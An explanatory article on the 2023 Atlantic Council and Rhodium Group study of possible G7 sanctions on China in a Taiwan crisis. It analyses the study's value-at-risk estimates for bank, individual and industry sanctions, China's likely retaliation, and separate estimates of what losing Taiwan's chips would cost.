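# "Sanctioning China in a Taiwan Crisis": the 2023 Atlantic Council and Rhodium Group study

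## What the study asked and which sanctions it considered

*Sanctioning China in a Taiwan Crisis* is a study of the sanctions and other economic restrictions that the G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada, with the European Union also taking part) might impose on China in a Taiwan crisis short of war. Charlie Vest and Agatha Kratz of Rhodium Group, a research firm with a large China team, wrote it with the GeoEconomics Center of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and published it on 22 June 2023. Its best-known estimate is that sanctions on China's largest banks would put at least $3 trillion of trade and financial flows at risk.

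The G7's sanctions on Russia prompted the study. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, G7 governments cut major Russian banks off from dollar payments, blocked about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and capped the price of Russian oil. Officials had at first thought the reserve freeze and the price cap unrealistic. Governments and companies then began to ask whether the G7 could do the same to China, whose economy is ten times larger than Russia's and far more integrated into world trade. In a press release from the Atlantic Council (2023), Josh Lipsky, who directed the GeoEconomics Center, called the study "one of the first serious efforts to try to answer that question". Members of the US Congress had already proposed a bill mandating sanctions if China invaded Taiwan.

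Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of 23.2 million people. Beijing claims it as part of China and refuses to rule out taking it by force. The United States broke off official relations in 1979 but still sells the island arms, and it deliberately does not say whether it would defend Taiwan against an attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026). G7 members disagree about Taiwan's legal status, which Vest and Kratz expect to slow any joint decision on sanctions.

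Vest and Kratz use "economic countermeasures" as an umbrella term for financial sanctions, export controls and other limits on economic activity. Blocking sanctions, the harshest financial sanctions, freeze whatever the target owns in the sanctioning country and forbid people there to deal with the target. The United States imposed them on the Russian banks VTB and Sberbank. Export controls ban the sale of listed goods and technology to listed buyers or countries, or require a license for it.

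### Why a crisis short of invasion

Countermeasures can deter in two ways. A government can threaten to inflict economic pain if the other side attacks, which is deterrence by punishment, or it can withhold the technology and resources that an attack would need, which is deterrence by denial. Once a war has begun, sanctions can also reduce the attacker's ability or will to continue. US policy towards Russia has included all three. Washington had long restricted military technology, it threatened sanctions with its allies just before the invasion of Ukraine, and afterwards the allies tried to weaken the Russian war effort. The G7 already practises denial towards China, notably through the October 2022 US controls on advanced chips. Vest and Kratz don't examine the design of such long-term controls, so they mainly study punishment.

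Vest and Kratz looked at crises short of an invasion because sanctions work slowly. Nearly all the officials and experts they consulted agreed that sanctions would follow an attempt to seize Taiwan by force. But Vest and Kratz cite war games by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, as evidence that without military help Taiwan would probably fall before sanctions alone could do much to China's armed forces. On this reasoning, the G7 has to threaten or use sanctions earlier, while Beijing is still deciding how far to go, if they are to matter.

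Vest and Kratz consider three kinds of crisis: a military quarantine, in which China restricts the movement of ships or aircraft to Taiwan; sweeping punitive limits on trade across the strait; and large cyberattacks or other disruption of Taiwan's telecommunications. A quarantine need not involve any shooting. China might only require ships to clear customs in a mainland port before sailing on to Taiwan. One speaker in a Hoover Institution discussion of that case said it would be a crisis on the first day only if Washington chose to treat it as one, but that it could eventually give Beijing control over what Taiwan imports and even over its chip exports. Vest and Kratz name no exact trigger for sanctions because governments were still debating what it should be.

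### Method, and the meaning of "value at risk"

The study draws on eight months of consultations in Berlin, Brussels, London and Washington, including roundtables with policymakers and people from the private sector, and on interviews with G7 officials and experts. Vest and Kratz took the list of likely sanctions and most of the views on whether they would succeed from these conversations, and calculated the dollar figures themselves from trade, investment and banking statistics. Participants spoke in a private capacity, so a reader cannot tell how many held a given view or which governments they came from. Vest and Kratz assume that most or all of the coalition that sanctioned Russia would also sanction China, an assumption that their contacts in Asia-Pacific capitals thought reasonable.

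The dollar figures show value at risk, which is the size of the trade, investment or assets that a measure could interrupt. They are not forecasts of lost gross domestic product (GDP). Suppose a Chinese factory sells $1 million of furniture to a German shop, which pays through a large Chinese bank. If the G7 blocks that bank, the whole $1 million counts as value at risk. If the factory finds another bank within a month, the lasting loss may be close to nothing. But if the interrupted shipment were a small part that a car plant needed to keep running, the lost output could be worth many times the sale. GDP also counts only the value added at each stage of production, whereas the price of the furniture includes the timber and fittings that the factory bought.

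Adding the figures together also would not give a total cost. Some are flows, such as a year's exports, while others are stocks, such as the foreign assets a bank holds on a given date, and a freeze takes away the use of those assets without destroying them.

The study's $3 trillion figure measures economic activity at risk, but it was immediately mistaken for a loss. Magnier wrote in the South China Morning Post that full sanctions "would exact a colossal US$3 trillion toll on the global economy". Vest and Kratz had made this mistake a little more likely by comparing the figure with Britain's GDP. Rhodium Group had also measured activity at risk in December 2022, when it put the exposure in a Taiwan conflict above $2 trillion. Bloomberg Economics instead used a suite of models to estimate how far GDP itself would fall, in work carried in The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*.

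### Three channels of sanctions

Vest and Kratz started with the measures the G7 had taken against Russia and asked experts which of them it would most likely use against China. This produced three sanctions channels, each with a narrow and a broad version.

| Channel | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Blocking sanctions on a small bank with military or technology ties | Blocking sanctions on the central bank, the finance ministry and the Big Four commercial banks, with a ban from the SWIFT payment-messaging network |
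| People | Asset freezes and travel bans on a few officials responsible for actions in the strait | The same for many officials and business elites; at the extreme, most of the Politburo and Xi Jinping himself |
| Industries | Blocking sanctions and export controls on two state aerospace companies, AVIC and COMAC | Export bans across whole sectors: chemicals, metals, electronics and transport equipment |

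The Big Four banks are Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, China Construction Bank, Agricultural Bank of China and Bank of China, which together hold about a third of the country's banking assets. Aerospace is the example of a narrow industrial measure because China's airliners fly on foreign engines. Vest and Kratz call this an asymmetric dependence because China needs the G7 in aerospace much more than the G7 needs China. Sanctions there could therefore do the same damage to China as sanctions on other industries with less harm to the G7, though G7 aerospace firms would still lose sales.

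Roundtable participants raised other ideas that the study does not pursue, including sanctions on Macau's casinos, controls on China's digital companies and a halt to repayments of dollar debts under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of lending and construction abroad. The study also gives little attention to how China would respond, beyond the aerospace example. The same two institutions examined this in a sequel, the Atlantic Council's *Retaliation and Resilience* (2024), and acknowledged that the first study had largely left it open.

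Vest and Kratz mention sanctions on midsize banks as a possible middle course between the narrow and broad versions, with moderate effects and many of the same limitations, but they do not estimate those effects. Hugo Bromley, co-author of a later report on the subject, argued in a Hoover Institution conversation that Western governments are caught between symbolic sanctions with no serious economic effect and a "Russia plus" regime that would not be viable against China. The narrow measures on banks and people belong to the symbolic group, and Vest and Kratz expect little from either.

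### Small banks

A Chinese company that trades abroad mostly pays and earns in dollars or euros. Its Chinese bank handles those payments through accounts it keeps at large foreign banks, called correspondent accounts. A Chinese bank under sanctions loses those accounts.

Vest and Kratz give two precedents for US sanctions on Chinese banks, both of which had minimal effect on world finance. In 2012 the US Treasury sanctioned the Bank of Kunlun for serving six US-sanctioned Iranian banks. In 2017 it cut off the Bank of Dandong from the dollar system for helping North Korea evade sanctions. Dandong had processed $844 million of cross-border transactions in 2016, while China's foreign trade in 2022 was roughly 8,000 times as large.

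The effect on the targets' customers was small too, because Kunlun and Dandong kept their links to the rest of the Chinese banking system. Roundtable participants noted that the two banks could therefore go on serving Iranian and North Korean clients. A Chinese arms manufacturer would have an easier time still, since it could take its business to another state-run bank and get dollars there. What remains, in Vest and Kratz's judgement, is a signal that larger banks may be next. (Their text describes sanctions on one small bank and their summary table on several. The argument is the same for either, so long as the big banks stay open.)

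A later European case complicates this a little. In July 2025 the EU blacklisted Chinese banks for the first time. Bermingham's *European Union sanctions 2 Chinese banks over aid to Russia* identifies them as two rural lenders from Heihe and Suifenhe, cities near the Russian border. The EU accused them of providing cryptocurrency services that helped clients get round its sanctions on Russia, according to the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT (2025). Beijing retaliated the next month against two Lithuanian banks. In April 2026 the EU delisted the Chinese banks, and China dropped its countermeasures a day later (Thomson Reuters, *China cancels countermeasures against two EU financial institutions*, 2026). According to the law firm Arendt's *EU adopts 20th package of restrictive measures against Russia*, the EU removed institutions from its list that month because they had committed to comply with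 its sanctions.

So a listing can change a small bank's behaviour. Changing China's policy on Taiwan is a much more ambitious aim, and there is no evidence in the episode that Beijing altered its policy towards Russia.

The United States has been wary of sanctioning bigger Chinese banks, even in wartime. In April 2026, during its war with Iran, the Treasury sent letters warning two Chinese banks of possible secondary sanctions, which penalize outsiders for dealing with a sanctioned party. Bloomberg's *Bessent Says Chinese Banks Warned About Iran Sanctions Risk* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would not name them. When Bessent announced an "economic onslaught" on Iran in late August, the new sanctions list still included none of the Chinese financial institutions suspected of helping Iran sell its oil. Asked about the delay in penalties, Bessent replied, "Why would I want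 to blow up the global financial system?" Lawder and Pamuk (2026), in *US threatens countries doing business with Iran, but holds off on penalties*, also describe how quickly Iran sets up new front companies when Washington blacklists old ones.

Substantial sums move through such channels. *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks* (Shalal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Treasury sanctioned dozens more people and entities, and that its financial-crimes office identified nearly $15 billion of activity since January 2025 with potential links to Iranian shadow banking. Iran has had to build these routes under decades of sanctions, while a Chinese military supplier cut off from one small bank would need only a simpler arrangement.

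### Officials and business elites

Sanctions on individuals freeze their foreign assets and usually bar them from travel. G7 members and their allies had sanctioned more than 9,600 Russian-linked people since 2014, and by March 2023 a joint task force had blocked over $58 billion of their assets. Such sanctions were rare against China. Vest and Kratz count 42 officials the United States had sanctioned over Hong Kong by May 2023, and four the EU had sanctioned over abuses in Xinjiang.

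In a Taiwan crisis, the sanctions list would probably begin with people directly responsible for events in the strait, such as senior commanders or members of the Central Military Commission, which controls the armed forces. Vest and Kratz expect sanctions on these people to affect almost no money. Officials of that rank are under close political scrutiny, and the party is unlikely to let them keep large holdings abroad. Most of them would also agree with Xi about Taiwan, and pressure might even harden their position. Li Shangfu, China's defence minister when the study appeared, was already under US sanctions.

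Widening the list to more officials, their associates and politically connected business people would catch more wealth. How much more is very hard to know, because families hold it through relatives, third parties and offshore companies. Vest and Kratz relied on press investigations and leaked records. In 2012, Bloomberg reported that Xi's extended family held more than $400 million in businesses and property, and the New York Times linked $2.7 billion to former premier Wen Jiabao's circle. Leaked files later tied relatives of both men to companies in the British Virgin Islands but did not show what the companies owned. Vest and Kratz infer from these cases that sanctions could reach tens of billions of dollars in assets. This is the weakest number in the study, because it extrapolates from a few families' fortunes to a whole elite and because the two newspaper totals, as Vest and Kratz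 report them, do not separate wealth abroad from wealth in China.

The data on business wealth are firmer. Of China's 200 richest people, 29 sat in the national legislature or its advisory body, and those 29 were worth a combined $278 billion. But the data are less useful, because much of that wealth is business activity inside China, which a G7 freeze cannot reach. A ban on wealth-management services would also have limited reach, because Chinese clients overwhelmingly use managers in Hong Kong, while Switzerland, Britain and the United States together account for under 5 percent.

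Some roundtable participants thought personal sanctions might hurt more than they had in Russia, where many officials had been adapting to them since 2014. Most Chinese targets would be facing sanctions for the first time, and exposing a foreign fortune could be enough to end a career. But sanctions are only useful if the people they hurt can change the policy. Business leaders already have the most to lose from a conflict over Taiwan, and Xi's crackdowns on the technology and financial industries have reduced whatever influence they had. Vest and Kratz think sanctions on Xi and the rest of the top leadership would be largely symbolic. They still think it very likely that the G7 would consider listing Chinese officials in a major crisis, since this would do little harm to G7 economies and would make the group's disapproval plain.

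## Estimates from trade and banking statistics

The study's large dollar figures come from the broad measures against banks and industries. Vest and Kratz calculated these figures without an economic model, so a reader can check most of the steps.

### The $3 trillion estimate

Chinese banks do not systematically report how much cross-border business they settle. To estimate how much the Big Four handle, Vest and Kratz assumed that the four banks' share of China's cross-border trade and investment equals their share of all Chinese banks' foreign assets. They did not publish their arithmetic, so the calculation below is a reconstruction that uses only their inputs.

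The Big Four had about $586 billion of assets abroad that sanctions would freeze, or 39 percent of the Chinese banking sector's $1.5 trillion. China's trade in goods and services came to $6.8 trillion. Adding $384 billion of repatriated income, $330 billion of direct investment and $381 billion of portfolio investment (shares and bonds) gives about $7.9 trillion of cross-border flows, of which trade makes up 86 percent. Taking 39 percent of the total gives $3.1 trillion, which is so close to the published figure that Vest and Kratz probably did much the same.

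The assumption about shares is the weak point, because a bank can own many foreign bonds and process few customer payments, or the reverse. One alternative is to use the Big Four's share of all Chinese banking assets, at home and abroad, which is about a third. A second doubt is that payments in renminbi may not need a dollar or euro account. Chinese companies settle 77 percent of their trade in foreign currencies, mainly dollars and euros.

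| Flows counted | Total | Big Four share | Value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trade and investment | $7.9 trillion | 39% | $3.1 trillion |
| Foreign-currency trade, all investment | $6.3 trillion | 39% | $2.5 trillion |
| All trade and investment | $7.9 trillion | 33% | $2.6 trillion |
| Foreign-currency trade, all investment | $6.3 trillion | 33% | $2.1 trillion |

Leaving out all renminbi trade probably goes too far, since blocking sanctions would forbid people in the G7 from dealing with the four banks in any currency. Still, the inputs support "two to three trillion dollars" better than the "at least $3 trillion" in the study's summary. In the body of the study, Vest and Kratz more carefully write "approximately $3 trillion" and call it a rough estimate, though they think it is probably too low.

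The disruption would start in the correspondent accounts that Chinese banks keep abroad. Under blocking sanctions, a bank in New York would have to freeze a sanctioned Chinese bank's account and refuse new payments. A Chinese factory could then no longer collect dollars from its American customer through its usual bank, even though both would still want the sale.

Vest and Kratz expect Chinese traders to move to unsanctioned banks over time and to do more business in renminbi, but they doubt that smaller banks could meet the demand quickly. If the Big Four handle 39 percent of the business, as the study assumes, the other banks would have to expand theirs by nearly two thirds to replace them. Foreign banks might also hesitate to open accounts for Chinese banks that could be sanctioned next.

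Nobody knows how long traders would need to switch to other banks, and the amount interrupted depends heavily on this because the $3 trillion covers a full year's business. If switching took three months, about $750 billion in payments would be interrupted, and many of those would only be delayed. The "toll" in Magnier's newspaper report would be right only if the payments failed for a whole year, no other bank took over any of them, and the unsold goods were worth nothing.

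Russia offers a partial test of how much bank sanctions reduce trade. G7 trade with Russia fell by more than half in 2022, but according to the Atlantic Council, G7 countries still exported almost $25 billion of goods other than food and medical products, despite sanctions on many major Russian banks. Part of the fall was also due to G7 bans on many exports and to some companies leaving voluntarily.

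The estimate excludes China's official reserves, which were $3.3 trillion at the end of 2022, even though sanctions on the central bank would freeze the reserves it keeps with foreign custodians. Vest and Kratz mention the exclusion but don't explain it. The likely reason is that reserves are a stock of savings, while the $3 trillion is a yearly flow of payments.

A freeze would still have serious effects. At least $1.1 trillion of the reserves was in US government bonds held through American custodians. Without its reserves, the central bank could not sell dollars to support the renminbi, and the currency would fall. Imports would become more expensive in China and Chinese exports cheaper abroad, shifting some of the damage to rival exporters in other countries. Commodity exporters such as Angola and Brazil would sell less to China. But Vest and Kratz do not expect China to run out of foreign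 currency. It sells more abroad than it buys, so dollars would keep coming in once exporters found banks that could legally receive them.

G7 banks' direct exposure is small by comparison. Chinese banks short of foreign currency would probably default on about $126 billion that they owe to G7 banks.

### Five industries

For the broad industrial measure, Vest and Kratz chose five industries already represented on US lists of Chinese companies with military ties: chemicals, metals, electronics, aviation and shipbuilding. Together they account for over 10 percent of China's GDP and employ more than 45 million people. An export ban would stop G7 supplies to these industries. Vest and Kratz also count the industries' sales to the G7, because Chinese factories would struggle to keep exporting without foreign inputs and because Beijing might ban exports in return.

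"Sanctioning China in a Taiwan Crisis" measured both flows as value-added trade, which credits each country only with the value created there. If a Chinese factory imports $300 of parts and sells the finished machine to Canada for $500, the Chinese value added is $200. Customs statistics would count the parts twice, once when they enter China and again when they leave as part of the machine.

Measured this way, the G7 supplies $153 billion, or 18 percent, of the content that the five industries import. $225 billion of Chinese value goes to the G7, which makes up 43 percent of the industries' export market. The two flows total $378 billion, about an eighth of the banking estimate. The trade and banking estimates overlap because the Big Four process payments for the same trade.

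Over 15 million Chinese jobs depend on exports in these industries, while about 1.3 million G7 jobs depend on supplying them. This is an uneven comparison that makes China look far more exposed. Vest and Kratz do not say that the Chinese figure covers only exports to the G7. Each G7 job also accounts for much more output, nearly $118,000 if $153 billion is divided among 1.3 million jobs. In dollar terms, the two sides' stakes are fairly close. Exposure also varies within the G7, with Germany heavily exposed in chemicals and Japan in electronics, which includes chips.

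The trade data are from 2018, before the pandemic and the tighter US chip controls of 2022. A bigger problem is that value added measures only what each country contributes while supply chains are working, and a sudden stop could also idle factories that depend on the missing parts. Vest and Kratz therefore call $378 billion a conservative count and expect that the true disruption would be far larger until companies found other suppliers.

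For some goods, the estimates could instead overstate the effect of sanctions. A G7 ban on iron ore exports would barely affect China unless Australia joined, and Vest and Kratz think that even then other exporters, such as Brazil and South Africa, could replace much of the supply. Western electronics kept reaching Russia through third countries after the G7 banned their sale.

### Aerospace

Aerospace products are the study's example of goods that China cannot easily replace. COMAC, the state company that builds China's airliners, listed 82 main suppliers for its C919, a single-aisle jet that competes with the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320. Only 14 were Chinese, and seven of those were joint ventures with foreign companies. All three of China's commercial aircraft models used foreign engines.

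Vest and Kratz estimate that sanctions on COMAC and AVIC, both state-owned, would directly put $2.2 billion a year of G7 exports at risk. Their summary gives the figure as "at least" $2.2 billion, but they acknowledge in a footnote that the true amount would be slightly lower, because the total includes spare parts for Boeing and Airbus planes already flying in China. Those planes make up most of the country's jet fleet, so the overstatement may be larger than the footnote suggests.

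The damage to COMAC would be far greater than that sum suggests, because an airliner without engines is worth very little to an airline. The C919 made its first commercial flight in May 2023, and China hoped to sell more than 1,200 of them.

China could retaliate by withholding aircraft parts or postponing purchases of Boeing and Airbus planes. It exported $1.2 billion of aircraft parts to the G7 in 2018. Most were simple, but shortages of simple parts can also delay production. In 2022, a shortage of wire connectors, which coincided with lockdowns in China, delayed deliveries of the Boeing 737. Vest and Kratz estimate that retaliation could affect about $33 billion of G7 aerospace exports, fifteen times the amount the sanctions themselves would stop. Western companies could also lose factories in China. Airbus assembled about a tenth of its monthly output in Tianjin, in a venture with Chinese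 partners.

In this industry, China depends on the G7 for technology, and the G7 depends on China for sales. The G7 looks more vulnerable when dependence is measured in dollars, but China does when it is measured by the number of suppliers. Which measure matters more depends on how quickly each side could adapt. Boeing could eventually sell a cancelled plane to someone else, whereas China has spent years trying to build a competitive jet engine. Retaliation would also hurt China, because its airlines need the planes and COMAC could not supply them without foreign engines. The $33 billion is therefore better read as the most that China could put at risk than as what it would cut.

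China's asymmetric dependence is also on the coalition as a whole rather than on any one member. If only the United States imposed sanctions, China could buy aircraft from Airbus and some parts from European firms.

### China's expected response

Wright, Kratz and colleagues (2024) considered two cases in *Retaliation and resistance*, the web edition of the April 2024 sequel *Retaliation and Resilience*. The first is a moderate dispute between China and the United States alone. The second is a severe dispute in which China responds to full G7 sanctions.

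| Case | Value at risk | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | $79.8 billion a year | US exports of goods and services to China that Beijing might restrict |
| Severe | $358 billion a year | G7 goods exports to China, without critical farm and medical goods |
| Severe | $477.5 billion a year | G7 imports of goods for which China supplies over half of G7 imports and over half of world exports |
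| Severe | $460 billion, a stock | Direct investment in China that comes straight from G7 countries |

In the moderate case, China would target American goods it can do without (such as imported cars), goods it can buy elsewhere (such as crude oil), and goods whose sellers have few other customers. Soybeans, at $17.8 billion, are the largest item. China bought over half of US soybean exports in 2022, but the United States also supplied 31 percent of China's soybean imports, so targeting them would hurt China too.

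In the Atlantic Council's breakdown, $238.6 billion of the $358 billion is in sectors where the G7's own export bans, rather than Chinese retaliation, would probably cut trade. Only $92.4 billion is in goods that China might ban, such as cars and plastics, and the remaining $27 billion is not accounted for. The investment figure is low because about 70 percent of the $3.6 trillion of foreign direct investment in China is recorded as coming from Hong Kong, the Cayman Islands or the British Virgin Islands, and some of that is G7 money.

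China could do the most damage by banning exports of all $477.5 billion of goods that the G7 cannot easily buy elsewhere, but Wright and colleagues think this unlikely. Nearly 45 million Chinese jobs depend on demand from the G7. The ban would shrink the trade surplus that protects China from financial sanctions. Beijing would also have to keep third countries from reselling the goods to the G7, which would mean policing and perhaps punishing countries whose support it needed.

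Wright and colleagues expect China to target exports that earn it little and employ few of its people but that foreign factories cannot work without. Their examples are rare earths, drug ingredients and graphite for batteries. Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets, among other things. By the Atlantic Council's figures, China mined 58 percent of the world's supply but refined about 90 percent of the metal and made 92 percent of the magnet alloys. If the dispute is with Washington alone, Wright and colleagues also expect Beijing to spare the other G7 countries in the hope of dividing the group.

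### Rare earths and aircraft parts, 2025–2026

A year later China did restrict rare earths, though over trade rather than Taiwan. It imposed export controls on some of them in April 2025 and widened the controls sharply in October, adding lithium-battery technology and some industrial diamonds. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, Beijing paused some of the measures for a year, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the April 2025 licensing rules still apply to seven elements, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in magnets for electric cars and missiles.

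Washington used aerospace exports as leverage. In 2025 it reportedly suspended sales of jet engines to COMAC and later restored them. That October, Trump said the United States could also restrict Boeing parts in response to China's rare-earth limits, according to *Donald Trump aims to leverage US aircraft-part exports to China*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post in October 2026. By October 2026, the US Commerce Department had slowed licences for aircraft parts bound for China and was limiting how many parts COMAC could buy, to keep it from stockpiling them. China wanted several years' worth of spares for 200 Boeing jets it had agreed to buy, but US officials were reluctant to promise them.

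These events match the forecast about which goods would be restricted. Both governments restricted inputs that the other could not quickly replace, and neither stopped all trade. The forecast was less accurate about the targets. China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons, singled out the United States. But the October 2025 rare-earth rules also covered products made abroad with Chinese material, so they threatened companies in Europe and Japan too, although the dispute was mainly with Washington.

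The episode also shows that value at risk is a limited measure of leverage. Rare earths and engine parts are a tiny share of trade between China and the G7, yet they influenced the bargaining more than their dollar value would suggest. But a tariff dispute is only a rough guide to a Taiwan crisis. Both sides wanted a deal and could withdraw their restrictions in exchange for concessions, which would be much harder if China were surrounding the island with ships.

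The dependence continued into late 2026. In October, CFi.CN's *美限供倒逼C919国产替代加速 长江发动机上机进程提速* (2026), a Chinese summary of brokers' research, reported that the C919 still relied on Western engines and that China had not yet installed its own in large numbers. In November, a committee of the US House of Representatives called for tighter aerospace controls but warned that companies in allied countries could take the business if the United States acted alone, according to China Money Network's *House China Committee Urges U.S. to Block Certification of Chinese Aircraft* (2026).

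Producers of the heat-resistant coatings used in jet engines still faced delays because of China's rare-earth controls, The Jerusalem Post reported. On 9 November Beijing extended its pause on the wider controls, but only until 10 January 2027. It also extended the suspension of its gallium, germanium and antimony ban until 27 January, but kept the ban on sales to US military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The meeting was warm but left the disputes over export controls unresolved, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

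## Estimates of the cost of losing Taiwan's chips

Vest and Kratz make almost no estimates about semiconductors. They take the October 2022 US chip controls as given and don't estimate what tighter ones would cost. Electronics is one of the five industries behind their $378 billion trade estimate, but they give no separate figure for chips.

*Sanctioning China in a Taiwan Crisis* takes its one chip estimate from US officials, who put the cost of a disruption to exports from the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) at $600 billion to $1 trillion a year. TSMC is the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufacturing chips that other companies, such as Apple and Nvidia, design. Avril Haines, then the top US intelligence official, gave the range to a Senate committee in May 2023. In *Top US spy says Chinese invasion halting Taiwan chip production would be...*, Landay reports that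 she called it a "general estimate" for the first few years after an invasion that stopped TSMC's production, and mentions no model behind it.

Vest and Kratz cite the range to argue that the crisis itself would hurt markets and supply chains, and that voters already bearing those costs might not support sanctions that added to them.

This argument involves both the cost of losing Taiwan's chips and the cost of losing trade with China, which discussions of Taiwan often merge. A blockade, in which China stops traffic to and from the island by force, would cut off the chips whatever the G7 did. Sanctions would add the loss of trade with China. A government considering sanctions during a blockade should therefore count only the lost trade, because withholding sanctions would not restore the chip supply. A quarantine is harder to judge because chips might still be leaving Taiwan under Chinese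 supervision, and the G7 would have to consider whether sanctions could provoke Beijing into stopping them.

### Rhodium Group's blockade estimate

Vest, Kratz and their colleague Reva Goujon had already studied the first cost in Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, published in December 2022. They assumed a blockade that halts all trade between Taiwan and the rest of the world, and left out sanctions and military escalation. Their estimate has three parts that total about $2.4 trillion a year.

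The first part is $565 billion of trade with Taiwan, measured as value added. Of this, $373 billion is foreign value going into Taiwan and $192 billion is Taiwanese value going out. The $565 billion excludes electronics and motor vehicles, which are counted in the second part. That part is the largest, at up to $1.6 trillion of revenue in industries that use Taiwanese chips.

To get the $1.6 trillion, Rhodium Group assumed that an industry's revenue at risk is proportional to the share of its chips that come from TSMC. If an industry earns $500 billion a year and buys 70 percent of its chips from TSMC, $350 billion is at risk. Rhodium cites estimates that TSMC made about 70 percent of the world's smartphone chipsets and 35 percent of the microcontrollers in cars.

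This rule could understate or overstate the losses. A car needs many chips, and a single missing one can keep it from leaving the factory, so losing 35 percent of microcontrollers might hold up far more than 35 percent of cars. But companies short of chips would put the ones they had into their most profitable products, so revenue would fall by less than chip supply. Higher prices would also push chips towards the buyers who valued them most. Taiwan News cites a 2023 US government paper that estimated a major disruption in Taiwan could raise the US price of logic chips, the kind that process data, by as much as 59 percent.

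The chip shortage of 2021, which happened while Taiwan's factories were still working, gives some idea of the scale. Car production fell by around 13 percent in Europe and by nearly 20 percent in Germany. Brian Deese, then director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the shortage had taken a percentage point off the US economy that year, according to Fortune (2022).

The last part of Rhodium's estimate is $270 billion of trade between China and the rest of the world. Banks lend $6.5 trillion to $8 trillion a year to cover goods in transit, which supports up to a third of world trade. Rhodium expected that in a conflict this credit would become at least as scarce for trade with China as it was in the global financial crisis, partly because banks would fear coming sanctions. An estimate that excludes sanctions therefore still includes some of their effect.

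Like the $3 trillion, the $2.4 trillion is value at risk. It also mixes value added, company revenue and trade, so it is at best a rough indication of scale.

Adding the two figures to get $5.4 trillion would count many of the same sales twice. Suppose a factory in Shenzhen builds a $500 phone around a TSMC processor and sells it to a German shop, which pays through one of the Big Four banks. Rhodium's method counts the sale as revenue that a blockade could stop, and the $3 trillion estimate includes it as trade that bank sanctions could stop. If the processor never arrives, the factory can't build the phone, so there is no payment for sanctions to block. The $270 billion overlaps even more directly, since most of what Vest and Kratz counted is China's foreign trade. Sanctions during a blockade would therefore interrupt less trade than the same sanctions on their own.

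### Bloomberg Economics' model

In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war between the United States and China, the most extreme case it considered, would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in lost GDP in the first year.

| Fall in GDP in the first year | War | Year-long blockade | Heightened tensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% | 0.6% |
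| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |

Bloomberg Economics assumes in its model that output in industries that use chips falls in line with chip supply. In 2024, Taiwan had 62 percent of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips and 31 percent of the capacity for less advanced ones. In a blockade, production of advanced electronics such as smartphones drops by 60 percent, and production of cars and home electronics by 30 percent. In a war, China also stops exporting its own chips, which removes 32 percent of the capacity for less advanced chips. Production of advanced electronics outside China then falls by 75 percent, and production of other goods that use chips by 65 percent.

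Suppliers are affected next. A steelmaker, for example, sells less because car plants are idle. The industries that use chips directly produce 5.3 percent of world output, which happens to be the same percentage as the blockade loss. Cutting their production by 30 to 60 percent would by itself reduce world output by 1.6 to 3.2 percent. The rest of the blockade loss has to come from the effects on suppliers, from trade restrictions and from financial markets.

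The model represents sanctions as tariffs. In the blockade case, the United States and China impose 50 percent tariffs on each other, US allies impose 25 percent on China, and China retaliates in proportion. In the war case, trade between the United States and China stops and the allies' tariffs rise to 50 percent. When an industry loses both chips and export customers, the model counts only the larger shock, which avoids the kind of double counting that comes from adding Rhodium's figure to the $3 trillion.

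A tariff is a mild substitute for blocking sanctions, because an importer can pay a 25 percent tariff and still receive the goods but cannot legally pay a supplier through a blocked bank. The 5.3 percent loss is therefore not an estimate of the effect of G7 sanctions on China's largest banks in response to a blockade. Bloomberg Economics attributes the loss mainly to the missing chips and less to trade tensions. Trade would account for a larger share under harsher sanctions.

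The final step is a financial shock, which the model represents as a jump in the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to swing. The jump is two standard deviations in a blockade and five in a war, which is similar to the jump after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Bloomberg Economics warns that this may be too small, because share prices and investment now depend heavily on optimism about AI. The largest US technology companies make up more than 30 percent of the S&P 500, and TSMC's ten biggest customers are together worth $14 trillion. If Taiwan's factories stopped, a market crash and a slump in investment could deepen the loss. The comparison with 2022 looks weak, since the war in Ukraine did not cut those companies off from their main supplier.

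The estimates also leave out a Chinese ban on critical minerals and magnets, which would probably follow immediately in a war and add to the losses. But stockpiles could reduce the losses, as could a shorter blockade. Bloomberg Economics assumed a full year for simplicity and expects that a real blockade would end, or be broken, well before that. Even then, idle factories could need months to resume exports.

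The most important assumption is that production falls in proportion to chip supply. Bloomberg Economics introduces it with the idea of a "golden screw", a part without which a production line stops. Taken literally, that idea implies a much larger loss. World GDP would fall by more than 15 percent if all chip-dependent production halted in a war. Rhodium used nearly the same proportional rule, so the two estimates don't independently support this assumption.

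Other models produce quite different estimates. The Institute for Economics and Peace, a research group, puts the first-year cost of a blockade at $2.7 trillion, or 2.8 percent of world output, on its website Vision of Humanity. That is about half of Bloomberg's percentage. But the institute expects a larger loss for Taiwan, nearly 40 percent compared with Bloomberg's 12.5 percent. Both expect China's economy to shrink by much more than the world average, and the institute puts the decline at about 7 percent. Haines's range is lower than either world total, but it covers only TSMC.

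### Taiwan's share of advanced chips

Rhodium wrote that Taiwan made 92 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips, and Bloomberg Economics now gives 62 percent. The two figures may not be comparable, so the difference does not necessarily mean that the world has reduced its dependence by a third.

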